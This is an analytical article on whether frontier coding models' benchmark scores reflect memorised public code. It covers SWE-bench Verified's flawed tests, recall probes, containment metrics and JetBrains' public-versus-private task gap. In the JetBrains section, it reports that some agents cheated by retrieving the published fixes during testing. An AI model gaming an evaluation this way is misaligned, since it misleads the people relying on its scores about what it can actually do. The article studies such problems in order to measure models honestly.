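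Shared mistakes also make agreement between models a poor sign of correctness. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) pooled programs from ten open models. When they chose the programs most similar to the rest, they often picked a common mistake, an effect they call the "popularity trap". Choosing a varied set worked much better, achieving up to 95% of what a perfect selection method could.

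Nogueira and colleagues doubt that memorisation caused most of the shared failures in their study, partly because a memorised solution would have been correct. That argument holds when a model recalls a solution to the same problem, but a model could also fail by recalling a correct solution to a similar problem.

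## Recall of public repositories by frontier models

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then the usual test for AI coding agents. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, and many of the tests rejected correct programs. The announcement and several later studies show that models able to complete long software tasks can still recall a lot of public code, but it is much less clear how often they need that recall to solve a task.

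### Tests that require unstated names

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 public Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The changed code must pass tests the model isn't shown, including some that failed before the original programmer's fix, known as the gold patch. Experts reviewed 1,699 of these tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI kept 500.

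The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. The most common fault was a test that required a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. Other tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. In one case, the original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

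A model that can recall the original project can supply details missing from the issue. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with this name in about version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark, and a human programmer might know it too. But this knowledge gave GPT-5.2 an advantage over any model that had to work from the issue alone.

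### What three models reproduced

OpenAI then tested for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each answer. One judging model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI published one example from each model.

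GPT-5.2 got part of the description of a Django task, which said that the login code shouldn't query the database when there is no username. It recalled the file, the method and the new condition, including a check for a missing password that the prompt had not mentioned. OpenAI says that it reproduced the exact gold patch, but the two versions put the condition in different places:

```python
# Original fix, simplified
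if username is None:
    username = other_login_field
if username is None or password is None:
    return

# GPT-5.2's version, simplified
if username is None or password is None:
    return
if username is None:
    username = other_login_field
```

Some sites identify users by another field, such as an email address. The original code checks that field before rejecting a login. GPT-5.2's version doesn't, so it would reject a valid login that supplies only an email address. The model did label its answer approximate, and it didn't have the file to refer to.

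When asked about Astropy, an astronomy library, Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method and quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it. The gold patch only deletes those lines, so everything Opus quoted was already in the project, where an agent working on the task could have read it. The prompt also described the change as stopping an automatic conversion, which the deleted lines performed. The answer shows that Opus had memorised part of Astropy, but is weak evidence that Opus remembered the fix.

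In the clearest case, Gemini 3 Flash recalled both the problem and the solution of a Django task from a prompt that identified the task only by its ID. Django was accepting usernames that ended in a line break because its pattern for valid names ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The only new logic the task requires is replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

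Recalling the parameter name `edit_only` gives a model part of the structure, but it still has to write the code that makes the parameter work, whereas recalling `\Z` gives it the solution. OpenAI's examples show the recalled code beside the original, so readers can see this difference. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks gave strong evidence of contamination, so readers can't tell from the examples how common either kind of recall is. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but gives no figures.

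OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probe found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no complete gold patch. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). By that time, the launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had also included warnings of possible memorisation on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, many because of the same kinds of unstated requirement.

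### Building a project from an empty folder

*E2E-SWE*, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether a coding agent can build a complete project from a written specification, starting with an empty folder and without internet access. Each of the 186 tasks is based on a public GitHub project. The tests are new and check only behaviour that a user could observe, so an agent shouldn't need to guess internal names. The 13 models tested solved between 11.7% and 67.7% of the tasks.

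To look for memorised code, the researchers cut each generated file into overlapping windows of 12 tokens, did the same for the original project, and calculated

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|,

where G is the collection of windows in the generated code and R is the collection in the original. Containment is therefore the share of the generated windows that also appear in the original. In this invented example, each name, number and symbol is a token, and layout doesn't count:

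```python
# Original
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)

# A: wrong
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / 2

# B: correct
def mean(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

Answer A has 16 tokens and therefore five windows. Only the last window includes the incorrect `2`, so containment is 80%. All eight of Answer B's windows include the new name `values`, so its containment is zero. The measure can give a high score to wrong code that keeps the original text and a low score to correct code that changes only the names.

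Three Claude models had by far the most overlap. The last column compares the share of tasks each model solved when containment was above 50% with the share it solved otherwise:

| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Difference in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |

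Containment exceeded 50% on four tasks for Kimi K3 and on two for Claude Sonnet 5. The other eight models never exceeded 50% despite working from the same specifications, so recall is a much more likely explanation for the Claude models' overlap than common conventions. But a high score doesn't require recall, at least in the form of copied text, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks and its containment never exceeded 14.4%.

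Heavy overlap often didn't lead to a working project. Combining the differences in the table with each model's average score suggests that Fable 5 failed about 11 of its 30 high-overlap tasks, Opus 5 about six of 25 and Opus 4.8 about ten of 24. One reason could be that containment doesn't measure what is missing. An agent that reproduced half of a project exactly and left out the rest would score 100% on containment, but a project has to pass every test to count as a success.

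Recall may still have helped despite these figures. If the high-overlap tasks were harder than the others, recall could have helped a great deal without raising their success rate above average. The groups are also small. A single task changes the Opus 5 rate by four points, so even its 9.6-point advantage could be due to chance.

At 75% containment or more, the shared code very likely includes some of the project's main logic, because few projects consist mostly of boilerplate. But the researchers don't count logic and structure separately. Low containment for the other models also doesn't rule out recall, because the measure, like the AlphaCode search, misses rewritten logic.

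### The same tests with new inputs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (*RepoReasoner*, 2026) looked for recall by changing the tests inside public Python projects. They took a line that compared a function's result with an expected value, hid the value, and asked a model to predict it from the project's code. They then had a language model write a version with different inputs and a new expected value, leaving the other code unchanged. A model that had memorised the original value would do worse on the new version.

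All seven models did worse when they had exactly the files that the test used. The scores are for a single answer:

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% | 42.0% | −8.8 points |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6% | 58.8% | −7.8 points |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 45.9% | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 56.3% | −4.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 65.0% | −4.1 points |
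| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.4% | 58.4% | −4.0 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 43.8% | −3.0 points |

Wang and colleagues conclude that all the models partly rely on memorisation. But the researchers had asked for more complex test cases that included edge cases, so the new versions may simply have been harder.

Another of their experiments makes memorisation look less likely. When a search tool chose the files, the models often lacked some of the code they needed. A model that remembered the original values should have benefited from them at least as much here, but the losses shrank to between 0.8 and 2.5 points for six models, and the seventh gained half a point. Harder inputs would explain this better, since they matter most when a model has enough code to work out the answer. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because lower scores also leave less room for a drop.

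The models in *RepoReasoner* only predict values, so the results can't show whether a model recalls a program's logic or only its structure when writing code.

### Classes from before and after training

In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested seven models on 200 Python classes from a dataset that many developers use to train code models, and on 200 from GitHub projects created after 31 March 2025, which was after the models' training cutoffs. For each class, the models received a skeleton with signatures and descriptions, and had to write the bodies.

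This design comes closer to isolating logic because the prompt already supplied the structure of both old and new classes, so remembering it would give little advantage. If models had memorised the bodies of the old classes, they should have passed more tests for those classes than for the new ones.

Six of the seven models, all but Codestral, passed a larger share of tests on the new classes. Only GPT-OSS showed a statistically significant difference, scoring 9.1 points higher on the new classes. That difference disappeared in a second analysis, which pooled the tests for all the classes instead of averaging the classes' scores.

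The result is evidence against a large general benefit from recall, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For GPT-5, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 12.3-point advantage on new classes to a 3.6-point advantage on old ones. The old classes may also have been harder, or some of the models may never have trained on them. Rahman and colleagues assume the models had seen the old classes because the dataset is so widely used, but they can't confirm it.

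The tests add further uncertainty because a model could recall a method correctly and still fail them for other reasons. A program generated the tests, and many check details of types or depend on other software. Models passed only about 25% to 34% of the tests for these classes, compared with 84% to 89% for a set of handwritten ones. Comparing the generated bodies with the originals would show whether any individual answers came from memory.

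### JetBrains' private code

*The Kotlin Benchmark*, from JetBrains, the company behind the programming language Kotlin, compares public code with code JetBrains had never published. Most of its 100 tasks are bug fixes or changes to a program's internal organisation. Seventy come from 25 public GitHub projects and 30 from JetBrains' private ones. In early trials, some agents cheated on the public tasks, so JetBrains blocked their internet access and hid the projects' histories. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that agents often retrieved the published fix while being tested on SWE-bench Pro, which can happen regardless of what they were trained on.

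Each combination of agent and model attempted every task three times. In the overall results that JetBrains (2026) published on 20 November, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 75.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 73.7%. The order changes on the private tasks, according to figures reported by Antipov (2026), in *Думали, чем дороже ИИ, тем лучше он пишет код?*. The two public scores marked with an asterisk follow from the overall and private scores:

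| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.2% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.4%* | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.8%* | 60.0% |

Fable's score fell by 42 points on the private tasks, while Gemini's fell by only four. If the private tasks were harder for every model, all four scores should have fallen by similar amounts. Familiarity with the public projects could explain the difference, and Antipov reports that JetBrains' researchers consider this possible. It would also fit the *E2E-SWE* results, where earlier Fable and Opus models had the most overlap with public code.

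Other explanations are possible. All the private tasks involve backend software, which runs on servers, while only 20 of the 70 public ones do. Fable may be especially good at Android apps, which account for 30 of the public tasks. Comparing the private tasks with only the public backend tasks would remove that difference. Agents also kept internet access on the private tasks, although it is hard to see why this would lower their scores. The gap between Gemini and Fable is only about five of the 30 private tasks, so a different selection could easily reverse their order. Fable's own fall is much too large to attribute to chance in which tasks were selected.

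Even if familiarity is the cause, pass rates can't show whether the models remembered the published fixes or only the projects' internal names and conventions. JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026) gives one reason to suspect the fixes. Models trained on particular benchmark tasks improved dramatically on those tasks, but often not on slightly different tasks in the same codebase. Knowing a project in general may therefore help less than having seen the exact change. JetBrains plans to check whether the models in its Kotlin test reproduced memorised fixes.
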